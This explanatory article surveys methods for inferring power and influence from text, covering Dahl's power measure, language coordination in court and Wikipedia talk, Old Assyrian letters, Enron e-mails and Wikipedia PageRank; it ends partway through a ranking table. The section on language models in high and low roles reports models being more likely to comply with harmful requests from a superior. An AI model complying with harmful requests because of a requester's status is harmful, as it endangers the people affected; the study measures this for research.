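# Inferring power structures and influence networks from text: methods, reliability and uses

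## What it means to read power from text

Computer programs can infer from written records who holds power in a group, an organisation or a state, and who can affect whom. The records may be news archives, encyclopedias, letters or the minutes of meetings. A *power structure* is the pattern of who can direct, reward, block or remove whom. An *influence network* is a set of people or organisations and the ties through which one may affect another. Sociologists began to map both systematically by hand in the 1950s, and mapping them by hand still takes a lot of labour. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset on the careers of cabinet ministers in 141 countries that took more than 30 research assistants several years.

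Software now does much of the reading. *Mapping Political-Elite Networks in Europe with a Multilingual Joint Entity-Relation Extraction Pipeline* (Solovev and Lasser, 2026) describes a program that builds a network of politicians, parties, firms, banks and courts from several hundred thousand Austrian and Polish news articles. The program processes one article at a time. It first finds the names, then decides which real person or organisation each name refers to. This second step is called entity linking, and without it "Tusk" and "Donald Tusk" would appear in the network as two people. The final step is relation extraction, in which a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) writes down each relation that the article supports.

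Suppose an article says, "Prosecutors are investigating Jan Nowak, who works for the state bank." This sentence yields two records. One links Nowak to the prosecutors' office by the relation "investigated by" and marks the tie as hostile. The other links him to the bank by the relation "employer" and marks the tie as neutral. A million such records can be combined into a network. A cruder method ignores the relations and counts co-mentions, where two names appear in the same text, though these may not reflect a real tie.

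The result looks like a map of power, but the extent to which it is one depends on what power is and how much of it people write down.

### Three ways to measure power

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), offered a definition simple enough to put in symbols. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not have done anyway. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the thing when A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it when A does nothing. The amount of A's power is then

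M = p₁ − p₂.

In Dahl's example, a student has a 0.01 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor leaves the chance at 0.01, so M, the change in probability, is zero. A threat to fail him raises the chance to 0.99, so M is 0.98.

The difficult term is p₂, because it concerns what would have happened if A had done nothing, and no document contains that. People who study power therefore look for outward signs of it, and three kinds have dominated the field. Domhoff, in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, reduces them to three questions: who sits, who stands out, and who wins.

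C. Wright Mills studied power by looking at who held the top positions. For *The Power Elite* (1956), he used documents to list the people at the top of American business, politics and the armed forces, and looked at how the lists overlapped. Scott (2012), in *Studying Power*, describes the criteria: a fortune of $30 million or more, one of the top two or three posts in any of the hundred or so largest corporations, a seat in the cabinet or on the Supreme Court, or the rank of general or admiral. As Scott points out, the cut-offs are arbitrary, since Mills could have chosen fifty corporations or five hundred. A person in a high office may also have little say in practice.

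For *Community Power Structure* (1953), Floyd Hunter asked well-placed informants in Atlanta to name the leaders in business, government, civic affairs and high society, and then had a panel of judges vote on the names. He called the forty people with the most votes community influentials. None of them was African American. Hunter attributed this partly to real exclusion and partly to informants who could not or would not recognise the Black leaders who did have power, so he ran a second study in the Black community to compensate. Scott argues that this shows the method measures images of power. Dahl objected that Hunter had asked his informants which ten of the forty they would pick to decide on a project without saying what sort of project, so the answers could not show whether one man had power over taxes and another over schools.

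In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied power in New Haven by asking who won particular decisions on urban redevelopment, schools and nominations for office. He and his researchers used interviews, observation and documents to work out who had made each proposal, who had changed or blocked it, and who had voted for it. Many people took part in at least one decision, but only elected politicians were central in more than one area.

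The three camps disagreed bitterly because Hunter and Mills had found a small elite and Dahl had not. Domhoff reports that the methods usually produce about the same picture, and that a study of Dallas using all three reached a single conclusion. He sides with Hunter and Mills, however, and rejects Dahl's account of New Haven. Still, nobody in the dispute could observe M directly, and neither can a program that reads text.

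### How much of it gets written down

Offices are the best-documented form of power, because governments and companies publish who holds which post. When Zhu and colleagues gave language models a well-organized biography to work from, the models coded officials' careers at least as accurately as human experts. Human coders don't always agree either. Those who coded the ministers' dataset agreed at a rate of about 0.80, and below 0.70 on some items. Offices are harder to identify from ordinary news. When Solovev and Lasser checked the offices in their Austrian network against Wikidata, a public database of facts, only 18.5% of the pairs of person and office matched, partly because the models mistook candidates for office-holders. Documentation also drops off quickly below the top posts. Zhu and colleagues note that mid-level bureaucrats and local officials are largely missing from the existing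 datasets, and that Wikipedia biographies often leave out early careers and family ties.

Reputation also shows in how much attention writers pay to people. *How Newspapers Reveal Political Power* (Ban, Fouirnaies and colleagues, 2019) used nearly 50 million pages of local American newspapers from 1877 to 1977 and treated an actor's share of the coverage as a measure of relative power. An earlier draft, *Using Newspapers To Measure Power, With An Application to U.S. State Parties* (Ban, Fouirnaies and colleagues, 2015), ranked 19 House of Representatives committees this way, and the ranking correlated at 0.74 with one based on which committees members tried to move to. Politicians who became Speaker of the House averaged about 43 mentions a year in the five years before, 315 while in the post, and 43 again in the five years after.

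The better evidence that coverage tracks power comes from cases in which a law moved power from one institution to another. In 1934 Congress gave the president authority to negotiate tariffs, and Congress's share of tariff coverage, relative to the president's, fell from about 55% to about 40%. A mere preference for famous names would not explain this shift.

But newspapers also cover people and institutions because of scandal. Ban and colleagues found that the House Judiciary Committee ranked higher on coverage than on members' preferences, and they suspect Watergate was the reason. They recommend the method for actors whom most citizens find boring. Domhoff, in *Basics of Studying Power*, lists unwarranted newspaper publicity among the things that can distort a reputational study based on interviews, and a measure built from newspapers is fully exposed to that distortion. Magee and Galinsky,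 in *Social Hierarchy*, also distinguish power, which is control over resources that people value, from status, which is respect in the eyes of others, so flattering prose is mainly evidence of status.

Votes and minutes record the outcome of a decision but often leave out how it came about. Dahl ran into this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by influence, comparing how often the Senate passed a bill when a senator voted for it and when he voted against it. This method gives the top rank to what Dahl called the chameleon, a senator who has no influence but always guesses what the majority will do and votes the same way. It also ranks a "satellite", who copies one powerful colleague, as high as that colleague. To detect either, a researcher needs to know what positions people took before the vote, and in what order. A roll-call doesn't record that order,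 but letters and e-mails sometimes do.

Power is hardest to read from text when it works by keeping issues quiet. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes nondecision-making, in which someone confines public business to safe issues so that dangerous ones never reach a vote. The paper also discusses anticipated reactions. A president who sends Congress only the bills it already likes will have a written record of unbroken victories without having any power over Congress.

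Filling such gaps by guesswork can produce a theory that no evidence could disprove, as Dahl warned in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958). If the visible leaders of a town turn out not to rule it, a believer in hidden rulers can propose a covert group behind them, and then another behind that one. A program that treated missing records as a sign of concealment would make the same mistake. Text can reveal hidden control only after a leak, a trial or a scandal has put it on record.

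### Nodes, ties and brokers

In a network diagram, each person or organisation is a *node*, and each relation between two of them is a *tie*. A *directed tie* runs one way, as "appointed" does, while a relation like "married to" runs both ways. A *signed tie* is marked as cooperative, hostile or neutral. A node's *degree* is the number of other nodes it has ties to. Degree is one kind of *centrality*, a number that measures how well placed a node is. Another is PageRank, which gives a node more weight when nodes with high weight point to it.

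*Betweenness* needs an example. Anna leads a party, and Ben, Clara and David work for it. Eva is a lawyer, and Farid chairs a bank. To keep the arithmetic simple, the ties have no direction or sign.

| Person | Has ties to | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Ben, Clara, David, Eva | 4 | 3.5 |
| Ben | Anna, Clara, Eva | 3 | 1 |
| Clara | Anna, Ben, David | 3 | 0.5 |
| David | Anna, Clara | 2 | 0 |
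| Eva | Anna, Ben, Farid | 3 | 4 |
| Farid | Eva | 1 | 0 |

A person's betweenness measures how often they are on the shortest route between two other people. They get one point for each pair whose only shortest route passes through them, and half a point if they are on one of two equally short routes. Eva scores 4 because Farid can reach Anna, Ben, Clara and David only through her. Anna scores 3.5. She gets 2 points for being on the only shortest route from David to Eva and from David to Farid. She also gets half a point for the route between Ben and David, who can also go through Clara, and half a point each for the routes from Clara to Eva and from Clara to Farid, which can also go through Ben.

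Anna has the most ties, but Eva is the *broker*, the person who connects groups that otherwise have few ties or none. Removing each of them in turn shows this more clearly than the scores do. The other five still form a chain without Anna, from David through Clara, Ben and Eva to Farid, but removing Eva cuts the bank's only connection to the party.

This does not settle whether Anna or Eva has more power in Dahl's sense. Eva can pass on, delay or slant messages, but if Anna can dismiss her, Eva keeps her place in the middle only as long as Anna likes. A plain line between them would not show whether Anna has that power. Degree can also mislead when ties are positive or negative and the count ignores the difference. A politician whom everyone attacks, for example, will have many ties.

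### Scoring an extracted map

To find out how well a program extracts ties, researchers usually have people read some of the same texts and mark the ties that are really there. Say the readers find 10, and the program returns 8, of which 6 are correct. *Precision* is the share of returned ties that are correct: 6 out of 8, or 0.75. *Recall* is the share of true ties that the program found: 6 out of 10, or 0.60. *F1* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

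F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a program can't score well by being good at only one of them. A program that returned only one tie, a correct one, when there were ten to find would have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.10. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.55, but F1 would be 0.18.

In these tests, "true" nearly always means stated or supported in the text. A program could therefore score 1.0 on every measure and still miss every alliance that no journalist knew about.

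### Extracted maps and internal knowledge

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It calculates these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Engineers train the model on a huge collection of web pages, books, news and encyclopedias. A training algorithm compares each prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable. After a vast number of adjustments, the predictions are very good. Developers then turn the model into an assistant by training it further on examples of useful answers and on tasks with graded results. Nobody needs to type in a list of who governs what. Information about who holds which post and who has fallen out with whom makes the next word of a political news story easier to predict, so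 training leaves much of it in the weights.

People might mean two different things when they say a computer "knows" a power structure. An *extracted map* is an explicit network that a program builds from particular texts. Anyone with access can look up a tie, trace it to the article it came from if the program kept the source, and delete it if it is wrong. *Internal knowledge* is what a model has stored in its weights and can use without being given any text. It contains no list of ties to look up, so the usual way to examine it is to ask the model questions and check the answers. It becomes outdated as people change jobs, unless someone retrains the model or gives it newer documents. Restricting access to an extracted map does not affect what a model has already learned.

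In practice the two mix, since the program that builds the map is now often a language model. Solovev and Lasser require every relation to come from the article, but a model given this instruction still has its prior knowledge. When a passage about a famous minister leaves the right label unclear, the model may choose one based on what it already knows about the minister. This *memory shortcut* can make a model look like a better reader than it is, especially on people who have been written about a lot.

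## Inferring rank from how people write and speak to one another

The simplest way to test whether a program can infer power from text is to use settings where the ranks are already known, such as a court with judges and lawyers, a company with an organisation chart, or Wikipedia, which publishes the names of its administrators. Researchers can hide some of these ranks from the program, give it what the people wrote or said to one another, and count how often it correctly identifies the superior. People seldom state who outranks whom in their messages, so the program has to rely on indirect signs, such as whose style people copy, whose name they put first and how many people they write to.

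### Copying the other person's small words

People in conversation tend to pick up each other's way of speaking without noticing. If one of them uses a lot of articles or prepositions, the other starts to use more of them too. *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2012) calls this *language coordination* and tests whether it follows power. The paper takes its principle from communication accommodation theory, a line of research in sociolinguistics, which holds that the less power a speaker has relative to the person they are answering, the more the speaker coordinates. A rival theory held that high-status people adapt more, because they want others to understand them. Earlier evidence was limited. One study of linguistic style had used 15 Watergate transcripts with four speakers, Richard Nixon and three of his aides.

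The measure counts only function words, which do grammatical work and carry little meaning of their own. There are 451 of them in eight classes: articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, common adverbs, impersonal pronouns, personal pronouns, prepositions and quantifiers. Because none of these words belongs to a particular subject, the same measure works in a courtroom and on a website. For a class of words m, the coordination of speaker b towards person a is

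C = P(b's reply contains m, given that a's remark contained m) − P(b's reply contains m).

Suppose a lawyer replies to a Justice 100 times. The Justice's remark contains an article in 60 of these exchanges, and the lawyer's reply contains one in 45 of those 60, a rate of 0.75. The lawyer also uses an article in 20 of the other 40 exchanges, so the lawyer's base rate is 65 out of 100, or 0.65, and C is 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10. If the Justice had used an article in every remark, C would be zero whatever the lawyer did, because there would be no remarks without an article for comparison. Like Dahl's measure of power, C is a difference between two probabilities, but both can be calculated from a transcript alone. The Justice's coordination towards the lawyer is calculated separately and can be higher or lower.

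The researchers applied the measure to 240,436 exchanges between Wikipedia editors on the pages where they discuss changes to articles, and to 50,389 exchanges from oral arguments in 204 United States Supreme Court cases. They looked at two sources of power, status and dependence. Wikipedia's administrators have status because they can delete pages and block other editors, and Justices have it because they decide the cases that lawyers argue. Dependence arises when one person needs something from another. For example, a lawyer depends more on a Justice who leans towards the other side than on one who already agrees.

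The court results fitted the principle well. Lawyers coordinated more towards Justices than Justices did towards lawyers, and more towards the Chief Justice than towards the other Justices. They also coordinated more towards Justices who went on to vote against them, and those Justices coordinated less in return. The use of small words in an oral argument is therefore a weak sign of how a Justice will vote.

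On Wikipedia, editors coordinated more towards administrators than towards others, as predicted, but administrators also coordinated more than other editors did, contrary to the prediction. This is because administrators are elected, and the winners had already coordinated more than other editors before their promotion. They also coordinated more than the losing candidates during the elections, so ambition alone does not explain the difference. A tendency to coordinate with people seems to be part of the personality of those who win.

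To separate personality from power, the researchers compared the same people before and after promotion. Once elected, administrators coordinated less than before, while other editors coordinated more towards them. The largest change came in the second month. Candidates who lost coordinated more afterwards. This comparison is the best evidence in the study, because a person's character is unlikely to change in the month of an election. It also shows that inferring rank from a single snapshot can mislead. A program that had learned the principle and applied it to the administrators' replies would have ranked them below the editors they could block.

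Gender raises a similar difficulty. Women arguing before the court coordinated more towards the Justices than men did, and the Justices coordinated more towards men than towards women. This could reflect a difference in power or a difference in how men and women converse, and the data cannot separate the two.

### How well the small words predict rank

An average difference between groups may still not help much to tell which of two people outranks the other. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues therefore trained a program to pick the higher-status person from two people's exchanges, where guessing would be right half the time. They gave it three kinds of evidence in turn, and also trained it in one setting and tested it in the other. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

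| Evidence | Wikipedia only | Court only | Trained on court, tested on Wikipedia | Trained on Wikipedia, tested on court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 57.7 | 70.4 | 57.1 | 55.0 |
| Frequency of function words, length of remarks | 59.2 | 51.4 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| All words | 51.4 | 99.5 | 45.2 | 40.1 |

The program that used all the words was nearly perfect on court transcripts because it had learned to recognise lawyers from phrases like "Your honor", but it did worse than chance on Wikipedia. Coordination was the only evidence that beat chance both when the program was trained on court transcripts and tested on Wikipedia and when the two were swapped, though only by five to seven percentage points. The task is hard for humans too, as two people who knew Wikipedia well managed about 70% in an informal test. Researchers might learn something about a large group by averaging the coordination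 measure over many conversations, but at 57% accuracy it would be reckless to use it to decide which of two particular people is in charge.

Even the average effect is in dispute. Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018) reanalysed the same two collections of conversations in *Not that much power*. An automatic process called priming leads people to repeat words they have just heard, and its strength depends on plain features of the language, such as the length of the previous remark. If powerful people's remarks tend to differ in length from other people's, the resulting difference in priming could look like deference.

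Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts whether a class of words will appear in a reply from how often it appeared in the previous remark. They tested whether this link was stronger when the previous remark came from someone powerful. In the court data it was stronger, with a coefficient of 0.078 for the effect of power. When they added the length of the previous remark to the model, the coefficient became −0.103, meaning that speakers matched the word classes of powerful people less than those of others. In the Wikipedia data, the same change reduced the coefficient to 0.001, indistinguishable from zero, even though they had kept only the five of 14 word classes in which the effect of power had looked strongest.

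This seriously weakens the simple claim that people copy the powerful, but it does not refute everything in the original study. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of the same people before and after promotion. They also found only a very weak correlation between power and length (−0.059 in court and −0.018 on Wikipedia), and they only conjecture that length is the cause. The table above offers slight evidence against that explanation, since a program given the length of people's remarks did no better than chance when applied across settings. Still, people may well have changed the length of their remarks once they became administrators. Language coordination is therefore a doubtful sign of rank until somebody reruns the promotion test with length held constant.

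### Ranking merchants who died 4,000 years ago

Some writers record rank on purpose. Around 1950 to 1750 BCE, merchants from the city of Assur ran a trading colony at Kanesh, in what is now Turkey. Archaeologists have dug up about 23,000 of their clay tablets, and the letters among them open by listing senders and recipients according to strict rules of precedence. Bamman, Anderson and Smith (2013), in *Inferring Social Rank in an Old Assyrian Trade Network*, used these lists to estimate the rank of everyone in the letters.

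Within the list of senders, each person ranks at least as high as those named after them, and the same holds within the list of recipients. The person named first in the letter ranks at least as high as everyone else in either list. For example, in a letter from Aššur-idī and Aššur-nādā to Amur-Ištar, Alāhum and Aššur-taklāku, Aššur-idī is named first and so ranks at least as high as the other four, which gives four pairs. Among the recipients, Amur-Ištar ranks at least as high as the two men after him, and Alāhum at least as high as Aššur-taklāku, which gives three more. The order of names doesn't show how Aššur-nādā ranks relative to the recipients.

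A program can't simply chain the pairs together, because the letters conflict. Each one gives its author's view of who deserves precedence. The collection also covers about 200 years, so a merchant who is junior in one letter may be old and important in a later one. Families often named a son after his grandfather, so one name may belong to several men.

The paper uses American presidents to show how contradictory evidence about order can reveal that two people share a name. In its example, the evidence is that Adams held office before Jefferson, Jefferson before Madison, and Madison before Adams. This is impossible with three people, because Adams would come both before and after Jefferson. It is possible with four, in the order Adams, Jefferson, Madison and a second Adams, and there were in fact two presidents named Adams, John and his son John Quincy. The contradiction alone does not show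 which name is shared, since two Jeffersons or two Madisons would also resolve it, so the method can only propose an answer, which a historian then has to check.

For the merchants, the program works in repeated rounds:

1. It allows for up to 1,000 people and gives each a number for rank.
2. For every name in every letter, it picks a person the name might refer to. It favours people who already go by that name and whose rank fits the order of names in the letter.
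3. After many such picks, it adjusts the rank numbers so that they explain the orderings better.
4. It goes back to the second step with the new ranks.

The model allows individual letters to contradict the ranking. If two people have rank numbers r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first person takes precedence is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). This is 0.5 for equal ranks and about 0.88 for a gap of 2. The model therefore assigns a low but nonzero probability to an author putting a junior man first, and one such letter does not overturn the whole ranking.

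The evidence consisted of 4,191 pairs involving 717 names in 1,657 letters. Bamman and colleagues tested the result on the name Innāya. The historian Cécile Michel had shown in 1991 that it belonged to at least two merchants, a well-documented son of Elāli and a son of Amurāya who seems to have been a minor figure. The program usually assigned Innāya a very high rank, but in a few letters where the name came after those of people of fairly low rank, it identified him as a different man. Its identifications matched Michel's in 80.9% of the 142 texts covered by both.

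That figure overstates the program's skill, because one of the two men appears much more often and a program could score well by nearly always choosing him. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring the share of the gap between chance agreement and perfect agreement that the program covered, which here was 0.435. Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 66% agreement, and that the program covered a little under half of the remaining 34 points.

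The test also concerns identity, not rank, and the study does not compare its ranking of the merchants with an independent one. Because the program had little besides the order of names to distinguish the two men, the agreement indirectly supports the ranking, but only for one name out of 717.

Stratford and Browne, in *LinkedIn circa 2000 BCE*, criticize earlier work on these tablets for treating two people as connected if they appeared in the same document. One tablet may describe a sale, an order and a quarrel over payment, each involving different people, so they argue that a tie should come from an interaction. They split the text of 538 documents concerning the merchant Pušu-ken and his associate Salim-ahum into more than 2,000 separate occurrences and recorded who took part in each. Their objection is strong against networks of co-mentions but weaker against the ranking by Bamman and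 colleagues, which uses the opening of each letter, where the author arranged all the names in a single act.

Shared names are a problem for both projects. The Old Assyrian texts mention more than 100 men called Aššur-malik, and letters usually leave out the father's name that would distinguish them. Stratford and Browne concluded that the name Buzuliya probably belongs to two people because it occurs in two unconnected parts of their network. The same reasoning would wrongly divide Pušu-ken's wife, Lamassi, into several people, because her marriage involved her in many kinds of business. Stratford and Browne also had to remove Pušu-ken and Salim-ahum from the network before they could see any structure in it. Both men were within a step or two of almost everyone, but only because Stratford had chosen documents that mentioned them.

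### The Enron e-mails

Much of the research on rank in modern organisations uses the e-mails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Investigators took the mailboxes of about 150 employees, and the messages later became public. *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (Josephs, Peng and Crawford, 2022) lists attempts since 2004 to classify the employees by rank, using methods that range from counting e-mails to tracing how they flowed.

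According to Georgia Tech's *Email Language Tips Off Work Hierarchy* (2012), Eric Gilbert found that an Enron employee who used "weekend", "voicemail" or "okay" in an email was probably writing to a superior. Such clues are easy to overrate because Gilbert knew the ranks of only 132 people.

Agarwal, Omuya and colleagues (2012), in *A Comprehensive Gold Standard for the Enron Organizational Hierarchy*, built a much larger answer key. They searched the e-mails for attached organisation charts and copied them out by hand, which gave them 1,518 employees and 13,724 pairs in which one person ranked above the other, directly or through a chain of managers. They then tried a very crude method, guessing that the superior in each pair was the one who had exchanged e-mails with more people. This was right 83.9% of the time.

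Only 2,640 of the 13,724 pairs had exchanged e-mails, which limits any program that uses the e-mails between two people. Even if it classified all of those pairs correctly, it would have to guess the other 11,084 and would get about half right, for an overall accuracy of (2,640 + 5,542) / 13,724, or 59.6%. Counting contacts was also more accurate on the pairs who had written to each other, at 87.6% against 82.4% for a program using Gilbert's phrases.

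Part of this success comes from how the investigators chose the mailboxes. They selected people likely to know about the company's dealings, who tended to be senior. The archive holds all of these people's mail but only fragments of everyone else's, so they appear to have more contacts. Nearly half the pairs had one member from this group and one from outside it, and for these pairs counting contacts was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 79.3% for pairs within the group and 74.6% for pairs outside it. The two lower figures better indicate how accurate the method would be in an archive not selected by seniority.

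*Power Networks* (Lam, Xu and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network to identify which of two people was the other's superior, using the wording of their e-mails, the average length of the messages and the number of recipients. It first masked greetings and signatures, which could have given the answer away. Given a single thread, the network was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the best earlier method. Given everything the two people had written to each other, it was right 83.0% of the time.

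When one employee wrote "Don't use the ftp site while I am away", the program classified the writer as a superior giving orders, but the writer was a subordinate who presumably knew more about file transfers. The program also misclassified a superior as a subordinate in a polite message that thanked the recipient for their help and wished them a happy holiday season.

All these percentages come from an easier task than an outsider would face. Lam and colleagues tested only pairs in which one person outranked the other, as did Agarwal and colleagues, so the programs never had to work out whether two people differed in rank. Someone with leaked e-mails and no organisation chart would have to work that out first, and the accuracy on the whole task would be lower.

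The organization chart may also be the wrong standard for judging these methods. Prabhakaran, Rambow and Diab (2012), in *Who's (Really) the Boss?*, distinguish rank from *situational power*, the authority to direct or approve what somebody does in a particular task. For example, a human resources employee may direct an office manager on personnel policy but need the manager's approval on desk space. An annotator read 122 Enron email threads and marked who seemed to hold situational power. Of the 1,033 participants, 113 formally outranked someone else in their thread, but the annotator marked only 12 of those 113 as holding situational power. Most participants wrote nothing, so many of the silent superiors may only have been copied on the emails.

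People with situational power made more requests for action, joined the thread earlier and wrote more. The clearest sign was language that left the recipient little choice, such as "Please come to my office right now". Prabhakaran and colleagues used such signs to build a program that identified people with situational power with an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.54 for labelling everyone who wrote a message as powerful. The program relied on human labels for some of the signs, so it was not yet fully automatic.

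Human readers also disagree about who has situational power. When two more annotators looked at 47 of the threads, one found 19 people with situational power and the other found 13, with only 8 in common (kappa 0.47). In one thread, a manager named Bill asked a colleague, Barry, to let him know if he had time to review something. The message alone might be a request between equals, but Barry immediately passed the job to a third person, which makes the message look more like an assignment. Both readings are reasonable, and a program trained on one annotator's labels learns to reproduce that annotator's reading.

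### Language models in high and low roles

Language models may have absorbed habits of deference and command from their training text. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* by having six models play pairs of roles such as principal and teacher, Justice and lawyer, or head chef and sous chef. The largest effects were in pronouns. Earlier experiments on small groups of people found that leaders say "we" more and "I" less than other members. Four of the models did the same when playing the higher role. Words like "I" and "my" made up 2.32% of what GPT-4.1 wrote in the lower role and 1.66% in the higher role. Words like "we" and "our" made up 2.94% in the lower role and 3.66% in the higher role. Qwen 2.5 7B and a model from the Phi family showed no such difference.

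Language coordination, however, did not differ significantly between the two roles. Four of the models adapted their style a good deal to their partner in both roles. Llama 3.1 70B adapted on an average of 7.1 of the eight classes of function words in the lower role and 6.4 in the higher one. Vijjini and colleagues measured coordination differently from the Wikipedia and court study. They counted a speaker as coordinating if their overall use of a class of words was closer to what is usual in the partner's role than in their own, without checking whether a reply echoed the remark just before it. Their result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the earlier finding.

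Roles also changed what the models did. In one experiment, a model tried to talk another model out of an opinion, and GPT-5 judged whether it had succeeded. Persuaders in the higher-status role succeeded more often in every case, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. Models were also 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to go along with a harmful request from a superior. When GPT-5 was instructed to show no such effects, both persuasion and harmful compliance fell almost to zero, but the gap in pronoun use remained.

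A model's ability to write like a boss suggests that it has stored some link between rank and style, but this study did not test whether the model can infer rank from style. Styles linked to rank in one kind of text may also not be linked to it in another. In *The language of power*, Körner, Overbeck and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to describe themselves in up to five sentences and to rate their own sense of power. The use of "I" in these descriptions had almost no relation to how powerful people felt (a correlation of 0.08). People can hardly avoid the word when describing themselves, whatever their position.

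### Power that leaves no conversation

All of these methods need people to address one another, but people can hold power without doing so. Clarence Thomas had the same vote as any other Associate Justice of the Supreme Court, but by 2011 he had gone five terms without speaking in an oral argument, so the transcripts contained almost nothing from which to calculate his coordination towards others or theirs towards him. In the Enron archive, four out of five pairs of superior and subordinate have no e-mails to each other. Counting each person's contacts avoids the problem of missing messages, but it assumes that important people have more correspondents, so it would also rank an assistant who arranges everybody's meetings highly.

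These studies detect, at most, deference to someone who is present in the exchange. Suppose a company's largest shareholder telephones the chief executive once a month and decides which divisions will close. The chief executive then sends out the orders, and the staff reply politely and put the chief executive's name first. A program reading the company's e-mails would rank the chief executive at the top, which matches the organisation chart, but would leave out the shareholder.

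## Networks drawn from encyclopedias and biographical dictionaries

An encyclopedia can mention a shareholder who never appears in a company's e-mails, because its writers describe people from the outside. On Wikipedia, editors also link many of the names in an article to other articles. If each biography is a node and each link from one biography to another is a directed tie, these links form a network of people that a program can collect without interpreting the text. However, a link does not state how two people are related, so a president's article links to the president's spouse, rival and biographer in the same way.

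### A reader who clicks at random

Several studies of these networks rank people by PageRank, a method that Sergey Brin and Larry Page published in 1998 for ranking web pages. Imagine a reader who clicks through the encyclopedia at random. At each step, the reader follows a link on the page with probability α, usually 0.85, and all the links on the page are equally likely. With probability 1 − α, the reader jumps to a page picked at random from the whole encyclopedia. The PageRank of a page is the share of time that the reader spends on it in the long run. If every page has at least one link, the PageRank of page i is

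P(i) = (1 − α)/N + α × Σ P(j)/k(j).

Here N is the number of pages, the sum covers every page j that links to i, and k(j) is the number of links on page j.

Suppose an encyclopedia has only three pages, about a president, a minister and an adviser. The president's page links to the minister, the adviser's page links to the president, and the minister's page links to both of the others. With α = 0.85, the first term is 0.15/3 = 0.05, so

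P(president) = 0.05 + 0.85 × [P(adviser) + P(minister)/2]

P(minister) = 0.05 + 0.85 × P(president)

P(adviser) = 0.05 + 0.85 × P(minister)/2.

A program can start with 1/3 for each page, work out the right-hand sides, put the results back in and repeat until the numbers stop changing. They settle at 0.397 for the president, 0.388 for the minister and 0.215 for the adviser. The minister and the adviser have one incoming link each, but the minister scores higher because that link comes from the top-scoring page, which links to nobody else. The adviser's link comes from the minister's page, which also links to the president.

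### Direct links and "hidden" ones

PageRank gives each person a single score, which doesn't show how closely any two people are connected. Direct links between articles show only some connections, since two politicians may be connected through an article on an election or a law. Frahm, Jaffrès-Runser and Shepelyansky (2016), in *Wikipedia mining of hidden links between political leaders*, therefore used the reduced Google matrix. They picked 20 or 40 politicians from each of five countries and calculated how likely a random reader who starts at one politician's article is to reach each of the selected politicians next, either directly or through other articles.

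The calculation uses four tables of probabilities, or matrices. A holds the chances of stepping directly from one politician's article to another. C holds the chances of stepping out to the rest of the encyclopedia, D those of moving around within the rest, and B those of stepping back in. The reduced matrix is

R = A + B(1 + D + D² + D³ + …)C.

Read from right to left, the second term describes a reader who steps out, takes zero or more steps among the other articles, and steps back in.

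Most of that second term carries no information about particular pairs of people. The articles on the 20 American politicians have a combined PageRank of 0.00038 in an English edition of 4.2 million articles, so the reader needs about 2,600 steps on average to get from one of them to the next. The reader also makes a random jump about every seven steps, so the starting point has usually stopped mattering by then, and the reader reaches each politician roughly in proportion to PageRank. Frahm and colleagues separated out this part, which made up 96.4% of the American matrix. Direct links made up 2.0%, and the other 1.6% came from indirect paths that still depended on the starting point. They call these paths hidden links.

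A hidden link connects two articles indirectly, through other articles. *Capturing the influence of geopolitical ties from Wikipedia with reduced Google matrix* (El Zant, Jaffrès-Runser and Shepelyansky, 2018) gives the example of France and Latvia. France's article links to one on the Environmental Performance Index, which links to Latvia's. Anyone could follow that path by hand, and the method adds up a vast number of such paths.

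Some of the hidden links among politicians look sensible. In the British group, Theresa May's article had the strongest hidden link to both David Cameron's and Boris Johnson's, although it had no direct link to Johnson's. In the Russian group, each of the 19 other politicians had their strongest hidden link to Vladimir Putin, which Frahm and colleagues took as confirmation of how vertical power is in Russia. But highly ranked people attract hidden links in other countries too. George W. Bush, Hillary Clinton and John Kerry all had their strongest hidden links to Barack Obama, although Bush did not answer to Obama.

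Other examples show that the strength of a hidden link is a poor guide to the relation behind it. Christiane Taubira, a French socialist minister, had a strong hidden link to Jean-Marie Le Pen, the founder of the far-right National Front, because she had introduced a same-sex marriage law that the far right fiercely opposed. Frahm and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell a positive link from a negative one. Heiko Maas had the strongest hidden link to the former German chancellor Gerhard Schröder. The two belonged to the same party, but their times in government were more than ten years apart, and the best explanation the researchers could offer was that news articles about politicians' marital problems mentioned both.

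### What the ranking recorded in 2013

The American ranking, which the researchers calculated from the English Wikipedia as it stood in early 2013, shows what PageRank detects. These are eight of the 20 politicians, with the positions they held at the time.

| Rank | Politician | Position in early 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Barack Obama | President |
| 2 | George W. Bush | Former president, out of office since 2009 |
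| 5 | John McCain | Senator, defeated candidate for president in 2008 |
| 6 | Joe Biden | Vice-president |
| 12 | Sarah Palin | Former governor, out of office since 2009 |
| 14 | Donald Trump | Businessman and television host |
| 17 | Robert Mueller | Director of the FBI |
| 20 | James Comey | Out of government, FBI director from September 2013 |

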